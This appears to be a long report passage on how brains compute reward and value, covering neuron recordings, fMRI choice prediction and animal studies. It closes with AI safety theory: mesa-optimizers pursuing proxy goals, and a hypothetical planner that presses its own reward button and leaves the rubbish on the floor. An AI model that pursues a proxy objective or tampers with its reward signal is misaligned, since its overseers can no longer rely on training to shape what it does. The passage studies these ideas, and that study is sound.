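Another difficulty is that the responses often depend on what else is available. In 1999, Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz found that orbitofrontal neurons responded weakly to an item paired with a better one, but strongly to the same item paired with a worse one. This pattern looks more like a preference between two options than a fixed value for each. The human brain may contain both kinds of signal. In *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* (2023), people with brain electrodes for epilepsy treatment stated how much they valued various snacks. Activity at some orbitofrontal sites rose with the value of the current snack, while at others it also depended on the value of earlier snacks.

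Suppose we found neurons whose activity perfectly matched an animal's preferences. To show that they encoded value and not just preference, we would need a case in which the two differed, but we can't recognise such a case if we measure value by preference. Hayden and Niv call this the "neuroeconomic relativity problem". For example, experimenters can make people choose an item more often by drawing their attention to it, and orbitofrontal activity changes as well. We can't tell from the choices or the recordings whether the item has become more valuable to them or they are choosing it for some other reason.

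Hayden and Niv suggest testing whether the signal is additive. If one picture predicts 0.1 ml of juice, two such pictures shown together for the first time should produce the same response as a single picture that predicts 0.2 ml. They knew of no experiment that had done this. The pictures' identity could not easily explain a positive result, but the neurons might still be encoding the volume of juice instead of its value. Using two different juices would make the test more convincing, but experimenters would then need to know how much of one juice is worth as much as a given amount of the other, which they usually work out from choices.

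Defenders of value cells reply that the neurons can help break the circularity. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (2022) describes the recordings as a long-sought validation of the idea of value, and uses them to investigate a bias. When two juices are offered one after the other, monkeys tend to favour the second. They might value a juice more when it comes second, or value it the same but favour it later in the decision. Both explanations predict the same choices. The researchers compared trials with simultaneous and sequential offers and traced the bias to the stage at which the brain compares the offers, so the monkeys apparently did not value the second juice more.

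This reply partly succeeds. Once researchers have calibrated a neural signal, they can use it to identify choices that do not follow value. But they had to trust that the choices they used for calibration reflected value, and they assumed that the neurons encoded the same thing in both kinds of trial.

### Predicting choices from a brain that is not choosing

Brain imaging suggests that people assess the value of things even when they have no reason to. Smith and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Lebreton and colleagues in which people judged the age of paintings, faces and houses. Activity in the ventral striatum (which includes the nucleus accumbens) and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (low behind the forehead) correlated with ratings they gave the items in a separate task.

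In 2011, Levy and colleagues went further and predicted choices. They first had people decide whether to play lotteries, to find the areas of each person's brain involved in valuation. They then recorded activity in those areas while the same people looked at DVDs, CDs, stationery and lotteries, and used it to predict their later choices between these items. However, the participants had to decide whether to buy an item every few trials, so they may have treated the other trials as decisions too.

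Smith and colleagues avoided this problem by not telling people that they would have to choose until after their brains had been scanned. Hungry volunteers lay in an fMRI scanner and saw photographs of 100 snacks, three times each. To keep the volunteers' attention, the researchers told them that they would have to eat at least three spoonfuls of one of the foods afterwards. In the main version, each person made 50 choices between pairs of snacks after the scan, and each snack appeared in only one pair.

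To predict a choice, the researchers took the difference D between the brain's responses to the two snacks in each of about 45,000 small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. The probability of choosing the first snack was

P = exp(γ₀ + γD) / [1 + exp(γ₀ + γD)]

Here γ₀ is a constant and γ is a list of weights, one for each voxel. A positive weight means a stronger response to a snack in that voxel makes the model more likely to predict that the person will choose it. With so many voxels and so few choices, a model could fit the choices perfectly by chance. The researchers therefore used LASSO, a statistical method that sets most of the weights to zero. They trained the model on 48 pairs, predicted the choices in the other two, and repeated this until they had predicted all 50.

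They also had people rate the snacks and tried to predict whether a snack's average rating was above or below the median. Guessing would be right about half the time in each test.

| Prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| One person's choices between new snacks | 61.3% |
| A group's average rating of a new snack, from a model trained on the same group | 73% |
| A new group's average rating of a new snack | 60.3% |

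The individual predictions were significantly better than chance for 9 of the 17 people in this analysis. They were correct about 68% of the time for these nine and 54% for the other eight. The model for new groups was also overconfident. It gave its predictions an average probability of almost 80%, but only about 60% were correct.

An early version of the experiment had seemed far more successful. The first ten people chose between 200 pairs, and the same snacks appeared in both the training and test choices. The model was right well over 80% of the time, which made Smith and colleagues suspicious, because signals about a snack's identity can look like signals about its value. Among 45,000 voxels, some will respond to only one snack by chance. If someone chose crisps over nuts and nuts over raisins in training, the model could use such voxels to identify the snacks and predict crisps over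 raisins without detecting value.

Even the corrected model does not isolate one value signal. Its accuracy fell when the researchers used only the ventral striatum and ventromedial prefrontal cortex, two areas often associated with value. Using the whole brain probably helped partly because attention and arousal also correlate with value. The reason a voxel is useful matters a great deal for finding a reward signal, but not for predicting choices, which Smith and colleagues emphasise was their only aim.

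### A decoder trained on mistakes

Because the model learned what brain activity meant from people's later choices, it would also learn any mistakes in those choices.

Imagine people who wrongly believe that snacks in brighter packets taste better, and who always choose the brighter packet. In their brains, activity in area A follows how much they will actually enjoy a snack, and activity in area B follows the brightness of the packet. A decoder trained on their choices might give area A a weight of 0 and area B a weight of 1.

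Now they see a new pair of snacks, one in a bright packet and one in a dull packet. The bright packet produces 2 units less activity in area A and 2 units more in area B than the dull one. With γ₀ at zero, the decoder gives the bright packet a probability of e² / (1 + e²), or 88%. If we had instead trained the decoder on how much people enjoyed eating the snacks, and it had given area A a weight of 1 and area B a weight of 0, it would have given the bright packet a score of 12%.

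Both decoders use the same brain activity. The first correctly predicts what people will choose, but it would mislead anyone who used it to predict which snack people will enjoy. Testing it on new snacks would not reveal the problem, because people would make the same mistake with those. If people consistently chose the snack they enjoyed less, the decoder would give area A, the enjoyment area, a negative weight, so more activity there would count against a snack.

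Training on ratings instead of choices would help only if the ratings didn't contain the same mistakes as the choices. Smith and colleagues had people rate the snacks just after choosing between them, and expected people to justify their choices through these ratings. In 85 to 90% of cases, people gave the higher rating to the snack they had chosen.

### Forecasting what strangers will choose

People's brain activity sometimes seems to predict what others will choose better than their own choices do, which should not happen if it only reproduced those choices. In *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025) used small groups of volunteers to forecast the choices of large groups online.

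In the first experiment, volunteers in an fMRI scanner decided whether to give money to each of 36 film projects from a crowdfunding site. The researchers then asked 2,956 people online which projects they preferred. In the second experiment, volunteers watched 32 online videos, which they could skip after the first few seconds, and 992 people online said whether they would want to continue watching each one. After exclusions, the researchers analyzed brain data from 32 volunteers in the first experiment and 33 in the second.

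Activity in the nucleus accumbens forecast the online groups' preferences in both experiments. The forecasts used activity from about the first four seconds of each project or video, which for the projects was before the volunteers could give their answer. In the crowdfunding experiment, the volunteers' choices alone explained about 10% of the variation in the projects' online popularity, while a model based on the accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex explained 25%. For the videos, the figures were 0.5% and 22%. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex helped predict what individual volunteers chose, but not what people online preferred.

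To explain this, Genevsky and colleagues write a person's utility for an option as

U = V(shared) + V(individual)

The shared part might be the immediate appeal of a film about whales, and the individual part might depend on someone's budget or whether they have seen a similar film. A choice reflects both, so if accumbens activity mainly reflects the shared part, this activity in a few volunteers could predict what strangers want better than the volunteers' own choices do. In support of this, accumbens responses to the same projects and videos were significantly correlated between volunteers, while responses in the medial prefrontal cortex were not.

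The researchers also divided the online groups by how closely they resembled the volunteers in age, education and other characteristics, and the results fit the same explanation. In the crowdfunding experiment, volunteers' choices significantly forecast the preferences of the most similar quarter but not those of the least similar quarter. Accumbens activity forecast both quarters' preferences about equally well.

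The advantage of brain activity over choices is less certain than these results may suggest. In the crowdfunding experiment, the standardised effect was 0.66 for accumbens activity and 0.32 for the volunteers' choices, with standard errors of 0.22 and 0.16, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The difference was larger for the videos, where the volunteers' choices had almost no relationship with the online group's.

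The volunteers were also making decisions in the scanner, so these experiments do not meet even the weakest standard of independence from choice. *When Brain Beats Behavior* (Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson, 2017) describes an experiment that does meet it, in which people only listened to unfamiliar songs and their accumbens activity predicted how often the songs were downloaded two years later.

These forecasts are evidence that accumbens activity contains information about what people want that their own choices can obscure. They do not yet show that it measures reward, because the researchers still judged the forecasts by choices, in this case strangers' choices. A signal that reflected only how well a picture attracts attention might also forecast which films people fund.

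### From "active" to "rewarding"

Genevsky and colleagues interpret early accumbens activity as an emotional response. But the scanner measured blood oxygen, not emotion. Inferring a mental process from activity in a brain area is called reverse inference, because experiments usually go the other way, creating a mental process and looking for the activity that results. The strength of the inference depends on what else activates the area:

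P(reward, given activity) = P(activity, given reward) × P(reward) / P(activity)

Suppose the accumbens becomes active in 80% of rewarding cases and 30% of other cases. If half of all cases are rewarding, a case in which the accumbens is active has a 73% chance of being rewarding. If only 10% are rewarding, the chance falls to 23%. To estimate any of these figures, researchers must already know which cases are rewarding. They usually decide this from choices or ratings, or by assuming that things such as money and juice are rewards.

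*What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals* (Sambuco and Versace, 2026) shows how easily such an inference could go wrong. The researchers showed 23 people erotic pictures and pictures of mutilated bodies, neutral scenes and appetising food. Each food picture had a red or yellow frame, and one colour meant the person could have some orange juice. The researchers varied which food pictures appeared in which frame, so the two sets did not differ in content overall.

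The nucleus accumbens responded strongly to food photographs that predicted juice and less strongly to erotic or mutilation pictures, although people rated the food and erotic pictures about equally pleasant. If we judged pleasantness by accumbens activity, we would wrongly conclude that people found the food pictures more pleasant than the erotic ones.

This result fits the earlier finding that fMRI activity in the accumbens passed the axiomatic tests for a prediction error. On that account, a strong response to a picture means the picture raised the reward the brain predicts, not that it is itself rewarding. The same may be true of the snack experiment. People knew they would have to eat one of the foods, so each photograph carried a small chance of a real meal, and the brain's responses might have been weaker without that chance. But predicted food or money cannot fully explain value signals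 outside choice, since Lebreton and colleagues found them in people who were only judging the age of what they saw.

Choice also complicates the juice experiment. After each photograph that predicted juice, people had ten seconds to press a button to say whether they wanted it, and no other picture required this. The accumbens may therefore have been responding partly to the approaching decision or movement. Sambuco and Versace also compared trials on which people accepted the juice with trials on which they declined it. The accumbens had the strongest signal while people anticipated juice, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex had the strongest signal when it arrived. This comparison also uses choices to interpret brain activity. A simpler design would deliver juice automatically after one colour of frame and nothing after the other, so the two kinds of photograph would differ in what they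 predicted but not in what people had to do.

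## Innate circuits and rewards the brain makes for itself

In almost every experiment so far, researchers supplied something they already took to be good, such as juice, sugar or money. They could then study how the brain predicts it. But a prediction error includes a reward term, and the loop that Campbell and colleagues found in the striatum computes only the other terms, so the reward term has to come from another part of the brain.

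Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, call this the reward paradox. When an animal eats an apple, it gets a taste but no score. Evolved circuits might turn certain sensations into a score, an idea that the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has developed into a theory of innate drives. Juechems and Summerfield accept that such circuits exist for needs like hunger, but doubt that they explain everything, because a hamburger is worth less to a committed vegetarian or to someone nervous before an exam.

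If such circuits exist, researchers should be able to find some of them by tracing signals inward from a sense organ.

### Sugar in bees, flies and mice

A honeybee sticks out its proboscis, or feeding tube, when sugar water touches its antennae. It soon learns to do the same for a smell that comes just before the sugar. In 1993, the neurobiologist Martin Hammer studied a single neuron, called VUMmx1, that fires when a bee tastes sugar. He gave bees a smell and then, instead of sugar, an electric current that made this neuron fire. The bees later responded to the smell as if sugar had followed it. When the neuron fired before the smell, the bees did not learn this response.

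Hammer's bees were restrained, so neither the training nor the test involved a choice. The experiment shows that the brain has already evaluated the sugar by the time the signal leaves this neuron. But it doesn't establish that the neuron carries the reward itself, because an artificial prediction error would teach the bee equally well. In 1995, Montague, Dayan and colleagues built a model of foraging bees in which a neuron like this one carries the prediction error.

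Fruit flies have several groups of dopamine neurons, which connect to different parts of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for smell memory. In 2012, teams led by Hiromu Tanimoto and Scott Waddell identified a group that signals sugar. When they switched on these neurons while flies smelled an odour, the flies later moved towards that odour. Other dopamine neurons cause flies to learn to avoid an odour. Whether a dopamine signal in flies acts as reward or punishment therefore depends largely on where the neuron connects, and researchers could in principle read this from a wiring diagram. But they worked out which connections signal reward and which signal punishment by letting flies choose between two smells.

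In mice, researchers have followed one signal from the gut. The puzzle behind the work is how animals come to like the flavours of nutritious foods when the gut detects the nutrients only after the flavour has reached the tongue (The Transmitter, *How the brain learns about the nutrient content of food*, 2026). In *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors* (2025), Grove, Hakimi and colleagues repeated the two-flavour test from the first section, sending glucose into the stomach with one flavour and water with the other. Over six days of training, the mice's preference for the glucose flavour rose from 35% to 81%. When the team silenced dopamine neurons in the VTA throughout training, the preference stayed at about 50%.

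Nutrients in the stomach raised dopamine at the front of the basolateral amygdala, a region deep in the side of the brain, and mainly on the left. They did not raise it in the striatum, where most of the experiments in earlier sections took place. The rise in the amygdala began about 48 seconds after the infusion started. For sugar, it depended on a sensor in the intestine called SGLT1. Glucose and a modified form of glucose that the body cannot use for energy both activate this sensor, and both raised dopamine. Fructose, which has about as many calories as glucose but does not activate the sensor, had no effect. At this point in the circuit, the brain rewards what the sensor detects rather than the energy the animal gets, so someone who knew only that mice need energy would have guessed the wrong reward function.

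Next, instead of giving mice nutrients, Grove and colleagues used light to stimulate dopamine fibres at the front of the amygdala 20 seconds after the mice licked a calorie-free flavour. The mice came to prefer that flavour. Stimulation in four other areas did not have this effect. But the mice would not work for stimulation at the front of the amygdala, and it did not make them eat more. A researcher who looked for reward signals in the traditional way, by testing what animals will work for, would have missed this one.

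The signal seems to give value only to flavours, which may also explain why animals that learn to lick a flavour for nutrients in the stomach do not learn to press a lever for them. But the experiment again tested learning with a choice between two bottles, and again the dopamine could signal either reward or a prediction error. If it signals an error, it should shrink once the mouse has learned that the flavour predicts nutrients.

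### Reward as progress towards a set point

Nutrients are worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one. In 2014, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a reward function that explains why. Juechems and Summerfield describe how the theory represents the state of the body as a point in a space with one dimension for each need. Somewhere in this space is a set point, where the animal has enough of everything. The reward for an event is the amount by which it brings the body closer to the set point:

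r = D(now) − D(next)

Here D is the distance from the set point. Suppose the set point is 10 units of water and 10 of food, and we measure distance in a straight line, though the full theory allows other measures. A rat with 4 units of water and 8 of food is √(6² + 2²) = 6.32 from the set point. Drinking 2 units brings it to 6 and 8, which is 4.47 away, so the reward is 1.85.

| Water and food before | Event | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
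|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8 | Drinks 2 units | 6.32 | 4.47 | 1.85 |
| 4 and 8 | Eats 2 units | 6.32 | 6.00 | 0.32 |
| 8 and 8 | Drinks 2 units | 2.83 | 2.00 | 0.83 |
| 10 and 8 | Drinks 2 units | 2.00 | 2.83 | −0.83 |

The same drink is worth less as the rat becomes less thirsty, and is bad for it once it has had enough.

With this theory, we could calculate rewards from blood tests, without observing behaviour, if we knew the set points and how much a unit of water counts compared with a unit of food. But the obvious way to compare water with food is to offer the rat a choice. Timing is another problem, because water reaches the tongue minutes before it changes the blood. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses the taste to estimate the effect in advance. The reward would then depend on the brain's estimate, which a blood test cannot measure.

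The theory also sheds light on the thirsty rat in the first section, which might have been pressing a lever to get something good or to get rid of something bad. We saw earlier that adding γΦ(next) − Φ(now) to the reward changes neither behaviour nor prediction errors, as long as the starting values differ to match. If we let Φ be the distance D, the new reward is

r′ = D(now) − D(next) + γD(next) − D(now) = −(1 − γ)D(next)

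Under this second reward function, the rat never receives a positive reward and is penalized at every step it spends away from the set point. If γ is 0.9, the reward for the first drink in the table is −0.45 instead of 1.85. A rat rewarded for moving toward the set point and a rat punished for being away from it press equally often and have the same prediction errors, so researchers would have to study the circuit that computes the reward to tell them apart. Animals seem to want stimulation of their thirst neurons to end, which gives some support to the second description.

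The state of the body does not always affect behaviour as directly as the equation suggests. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then let some of them eat their fill. When the lever no longer produced anything, the full rats pressed it as often as the hungry ones. When it did produce food, the full rats stopped after a few trials. Apparently, they had to taste the food while full to learn that it was now worth less. Similarly, salt-depleted rats sometimes failed to work for salt until they had tasted it while depleted, although they approached its cue at once.

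### A finch practising alone

Experimenters can give or withhold food and water, but a young male zebra finch learns to sing without either as a reward. He memorises the song of an adult male, his tutor, usually by about 35 days of age, then practises until his own song becomes stable at around 90 days. He improves even in a soundproof box. If he learns by reinforcement, his brain must produce the reward itself, presumably by comparing what he hears himself sing with his memory of the tutor's song.

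In 2016, Vikram Gadagkar, Jesse Goldberg and colleagues tested this in adult finches. They sometimes played a short noise over a particular syllable of a bird's song, so that he seemed to hear himself make a mistake. They recorded from dopamine neurons that connect to Area X, a part of the striatum that finches use for song. The neurons fired less than usual after a distorted syllable, and more than usual when the syllable could have been distorted but was not. Sensors on the birds showed that the noise did not change how the birds moved, so the movement theory of dopamine does not easily explain the result.

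*How Practice Makes Perfect* (Simons Foundation, 2017), the researchers' own account, describes a further test in which they distorted one syllable 50% of the time and another 20% of the time. If a clean syllable has a reward of 1 and a distorted one 0, the bird should predict 0.5 for the first syllable and 0.8 for the second. A clean rendition then produces an error of 0.5 for the first and 0.2 for the second. The dopamine neurons did respond more to the clean version of the first. Caplin and Dean's second axiom requires this pattern, in which the same prize, here the sound of the bird's own voice, evokes a larger response when it comes from a poorer lottery.

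A burst of noise creates an artificial mistake, so Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) studied natural song practice in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*. They separated six young males from their parents at about 47 days old and recorded dopamine in Area X from day 61 to day 100, covering 25 syllables. They took 124 acoustic measurements of each rendition of a syllable and calculated how close it was to the version the bird sang as an adult.

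Dopamine rose after renditions that were closer to the adult version than the bird's recent attempts had been, and fell after renditions that were further away. The pattern held for nearly every syllable, and differences in loudness did not explain it. After a run of good renditions, an equally good one produced less dopamine, as expected if the signal is a prediction error rather than the reward itself. In a separate analysis that did not use the adult song, the researchers identified the changes in sound that came with the most dopamine within short stretches of practice. Over the next few hundred renditions, the bird's song tended to change in the same direction.

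Using the adult song as a standard has the same weakness as revealed preference, because it infers what the bird was aiming for from what he ended up doing. Dopamine might rise for certain sounds because of a quirk of the finch's hearing unrelated to the tutor. If dopamine then strengthened those sounds, they would become part of the adult song, and dopamine would seem to have tracked quality all along. Kasdin and colleagues found evidence against this. When a young bird was adding an element of his tutor's syllable to his own, renditions that contained the element came with more dopamine than renditions without it.

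The tutor's song is a better standard because researchers can know it before the bird starts to practise. They could choose which song a young finch hears, predict which of his sounds will raise dopamine, and check the prediction on the first day of practice. They know that juice is rewarding only because animals have sought it out. For this reason, the finch is the strongest evidence in this report of a reward that no experimenter supplies. But researchers still need behaviour, because they have to compare recordings of the bird's singing with the tutor's song, and they know that the tutor's song is the target only because they have observed generations of finches copying it.

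Kasdin and colleagues did not test whether dopamine causes the learning in young birds, but other work suggests that it does. *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which young finches with little dopamine in Area X copied their tutors poorly. *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning* (Qi, Schreiner and colleagues, 2025) reports that young birds need both dopamine and acetylcholine to learn their song, but that only dopamine tracks how good the performance is. A chemical can therefore be necessary for learning without tracking the quality of the performance.

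Dopamine in Area X also does more than score syllables. Xiao and Roberts (2026), in *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, found that in young finches dopamine peaked near the end of the motif, the sequence of syllables that a finch repeats. As the birds matured, the peak moved towards the start, much as the response in Schultz's monkeys moved from the juice to the light. When the researchers briefly inhibited dopamine near the start or end of the motif in adults, the songs of 7 out of 10 birds deteriorated over the following days, compared with 1 out of 7 when they inhibited it in the middle. Extra dopamine near the start or end had no clear effect. If the peak were a simple teaching signal, extra dopamine should have changed the song too, so the peak may help to preserve the song instead of scoring it.

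### A sound that is good on a perch and bad in a song

A finch's choice of perch would have given the wrong answer about what rewards its singing. In *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds*, Murdoch, Chen and Goldberg (2018) put adult males in cages with two perches, one of which set off short bursts of noise when a bird landed on it. The five birds spent 86% of their time on the noisy perch, and when the researchers moved the noise to the other perch, the birds spent 93% of their time there. They preferred the noise perhaps because silence is a sign of danger to a social bird.

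The researchers then played the same noise whenever a bird sang a certain syllable at a low pitch. All five birds tested raised the pitch, by about 9 hertz a day, and so avoided the noise. A flashing light had the opposite effects. Birds avoided a perch that set it off, but did not change their song to avoid it.

Murdoch and colleagues tested whether the noise is unpleasant only while a bird is singing, and found that birds preferred the noisy perch even when they sang. They conclude that singing and moving around have separate reinforcement signals. The anatomy is consistent with this, since less than 15% of the VTA's dopamine neurons connect to the song system, and these are the ones that signal errors in song. Many other neurons in the VTA fire when the noise plays.

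So a question like "Is this noise rewarding to the finch?" may have no single answer. An economist who watched the birds choose perches would give the noise a positive utility, which would correctly predict where they sit but wrongly predict how they sing. The finding shows that one kind of choice cannot serve as the standard for every reward signal in a brain. It does not show that brain recordings can replace behavioural evidence, because the song experiment also relied on behaviour.

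### How a bird could learn its own standard

A finch has to learn his tutor's song, so his brain must both form the standard for judging his own singing and apply it. Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is its own reward*, propose that one circuit does both by learning to cancel the tutor's song.

In their model, while the young bird listens to his tutor, neurons in a hearing area receive both the sound and a timing signal from HVC, an area that controls song. Each HVC neuron fires at a particular moment in the sequence, so its firing indicates which part of the song is due. The connections gradually change until the circuit subtracts the sound expected at each moment. When the bird later sings, the same timing signal is present, and the circuit subtracts the tutor's song from his own, leaving his error.

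Suppose at one moment the tutor's song drives three auditory inputs at strengths of 4, 0 and 2. After learning, the circuit subtracts 4, 0 and 2 at that moment. If the young bird's own voice produces 3, 1 and 2, the remainder is −1, 1 and 0. The total size of the error is 2, and the brain could use −2 as the reward. A perfect copy would leave no error and give the highest possible reward, 0. The bird can learn the subtraction just by hearing the song repeatedly, without a teacher or a reward.

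Gong and colleagues built four versions of the circuit and compared them with recordings from adult finches as they sang normally, with noise over half of the syllables, and after becoming deaf. Deafness should produce a large error because the circuit then subtracts a sound that never arrives. In the finches, a few neurons became more active with the noise, and more did after deafness. In the version that best matched the recordings, learning changes the connections to and from inhibitory neurons. The team also gave the circuit's error signal to a simple artificial learner, which used it to copy a tutor's song.

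This shows that the mechanism could work and is consistent with how adult neurons respond, but not that young finches learn this way. A more direct test would be to record from the same hearing area while a young bird gets to know his tutor's song, and see whether the response to the song shrinks.

Even if the model is right, something innate must make a small error good and a large one bad. Evidence suggests this happens where a hearing area called AIV sends error signals to the VTA. When researchers stimulated this connection each time an adult finch sang a syllable at a certain pitch, the bird learned to avoid that pitch. The brain therefore seems to be wired to treat activity on this path as bad. AIV may also be closer to the reward than dopamine is, if its neurons signal the mismatch with the tutor's song while dopamine signals whether the mismatch was smaller than usual. According to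 Zhong and colleagues, the VTA receives signals about predicted errors from a different area, the ventral pallidum. If researchers could record both inputs separately, they would have much of what they need to solve the TD equation for r.

### Rewards that change with experience

On this account, two finches with identical wiring at birth would find different sounds rewarding if they grew up with different tutors. We could learn from a complete map of the innate circuit that a finch is rewarded for matching a memory, but not which song he remembers.

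Rigoli argues that learning changes the reward function in other animals too. Some incentives, such as food and pain, are innate, and others are acquired. In a typical experiment, rats first learn that a cue, such as a light, comes before food. They will then press a lever that produces only the cue. In 2005, Parkinson and colleagues ruled out the explanation that rats do this only because they expect food to follow. They made rats ill after the rats consumed the sugar solution that the cue had predicted. The rats no longer had a reason to want the sugar, but they still pressed the lever for the cue. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself, and that the rats' reward function had changed.

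The experiment shows that the rats were not pressing to get sugar, but it is less clear that their reward function changed. A TD learner would also press for the cue, even if the cue's reward had always been 0, because its stored value for the cue would not have changed when the sugar lost its appeal. If only the stored value is high, it should fall each time the cue appears and nothing follows, so the rat should eventually stop pressing, whereas it should keep pressing if the cue has become a reward.

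Rigoli also describes people adopting the incentives they see others pursue, and suggests that this evolved because it helps people learn from one another and cooperate. Juechems and Summerfield similarly propose that people acquire new set points during their lives, for things like financial security or moral worth, and find it rewarding to get closer to them. These ideas are plausible but much harder to test than homeostatic reward, because researchers have no physiological measure of a person's distance from moral worth. To identify the set point, they would probably have to ask the person or watch what she does.

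Researchers can choose a finch's tutor, but an adult human's rewards may depend on decades of unrecorded experience, and a map of her innate circuits would not identify most of those rewards.

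## Evolution, brains and trained AI: what the comparison can support

AI safety researchers are interested in the gap between a person's innate circuits and what she comes to care about because they expect a similar gap in AI. Engineers who train an AI choose a score and adjust the system until it scores well. They do not directly choose what the trained system will pursue, and it may pursue something that only happened to coincide with a high score during training.

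Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, introduced terms for this problem. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that do well by an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. In machine learning, the training algorithm is the base optimizer, and the score it uses is the base objective. Training might sometimes produce a system that is itself an optimizer. They call this system a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", and its objective the mesa-objective.

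Suppose an agent learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door, but an objective that gives 1 for reaching anything red would have produced the same scores. If later mazes have blue doors and other red objects, an agent with the red objective will skilfully navigate to the red objects instead of the doors.

Fitting a reward function to what a system does may not reveal its mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues call a perfectly fitted function the behavioural objective, and point out that even a bottle cap arguably has one, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever a bottle cap does and 0 for anything else. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on how it works inside, which gives researchers a reason to study the internals of AI systems, as neuroscientists study brains.

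Hubinger and colleagues also use evolution as an example, with evolution as the base optimizer and human brains as mesa-optimizers. To a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on through its own offspring and its relatives. But people rarely care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues call this only "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that such a mismatch can exist, and they do not expect it to hold up under close scrutiny.

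### Two different trainers

Discussions of AI often confuse two comparisons with biology. In the evolution comparison, evolution is the trainer and the brain, including its innate reward circuits, is the trained system. In the learning comparison, the brain's reward system is the trainer, and the results are the habits and goals a person acquires during her life. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, prefers the learning comparison. In that comparison, the genome corresponds to the code for training and running an AI, learning within a lifetime to training, and an adult to the trained AI. The engineers who write the code take the place of evolution.

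The same recording of dopamine means something different in each comparison.

| | Evolution comparison | Learning comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer | Natural selection | The brain's reward system |
| Training score | Genetic fitness | Reward |
| Trained system | The brain, including its reward circuits | A person's learned habits and goals |
| What a dopamine signal could tell us | How the trained system works inside, but nothing directly about fitness | Part of how the training works, but not what the person ends up pursuing |

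For example, dopamine in Grove and Hakimi's mice followed a sugar sensor in the gut, even when the mice could not use the sugar for energy. This is a mismatch between the trainer and the trained system in the evolution comparison, because selection favoured mice that got enough energy, but not in the learning comparison, because the sensor helps to determine the reward. The recording does not show whether the mouse then seeks out the flavour.

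Even if we compare evolution to AI training, the brain's reward function need not be its mesa-objective. A mesa-objective is the standard a system uses to choose between plans, whereas reward might only strengthen the behavior that came before it.

### Does a trained agent pursue its reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that trained agents will generally not make reward their main goal. Suppose you go out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward, and your brain strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as noticing that the pizza shop was nearby or looking forward to seeing your friends. These thoughts are about pizza and friends, so strengthening them doesn't make you care about reward. You would be more likely to start caring about reward if you had ordered the pizza because you expected it to activate your reward circuits.

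Turner applies the same reasoning to a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. If the robot's computations are about rubbish, pressing the button strengthens those computations. Turner asks why we should expect the robot to start pursuing reward, when we would not expect it to start pursuing blue walls just because it had always worked in a blue room.

One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue fitness, so selecting for something does not guarantee a system that pursues it. Selection for reward also favours agents that pursue anything that reliably goes with reward. In the maze with red doors, agents that look for red objects do as well as agents that look for doors or for reward.

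Another objection is based on proofs that some reinforcement-learning algorithms converge on the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner points out that these proofs depend on conditions that real agents don't meet, such as trying every possible action, which would soon kill the agent. If the proofs applied to people and a very rewarding drug existed on the other side of the world, everyone would eventually travel there to take it.

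Some of the animal experiments fit Turner's view well, because a signal trained the animal without becoming its goal. Dopamine in the amygdala trained Grove and Hakimi's mice to prefer a flavour, but the mice would not work for the dopamine itself. Pan-Vazquez and colleagues' mice seemed to work for the tone that came before dopamine stimulation rather than for the stimulation itself.

In the salt experiment, rats that needed salt approached a lever they had always avoided, before any reward had strengthened that behaviour. Their brains apparently used an evaluation of salt to guide what they did next. Turner's argument applies less directly to systems like this. According to a note added to the post in 2023, it concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's tendencies directly from the rewards it gets, without a model of what its actions will lead to. In the comments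 on a later post, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a reader pointed out that systems like AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, search through possible moves and contain parts that directly maximise reward.

But a planner can use a reward function without pursuing reward. Suppose the robot can either put the rubbish away while the button is broken, or press the button and leave the rubbish on the floor. One planner predicts how the room will look after each action and scores the result 1 if the rubbish is in the bin, so it gives the first plan 1 and the second 0. Another planner predicts the signal from the button, so it gives the first plan 0 and the second 1. During training, when the button worked and only the trainer could press it, the two planners would have behaved identically. Only the second planner is what Turner calls a reward optimizer.

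Turner accepts that people care about their experiences to some extent, and guesses that most would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. This would not show that people pursue reward in the algorithmic sense, because pleasure can occur without the dopamine signal that drives learning. Rats with almost no dopamine still reacted to sugar as if they enjoyed it.

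### Innate drives and learned goals

If teaching signals and goals are different, they may also come from different parts of the brain. Byrnes's *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (revised 2026) divides the brain into two systems. The Learning Subsystem, more than 90% of the brain by volume, includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are essentially random at birth and become useful through learning. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes largely specify its circuits, which send rewards to the Learning Subsystem, among other functions.

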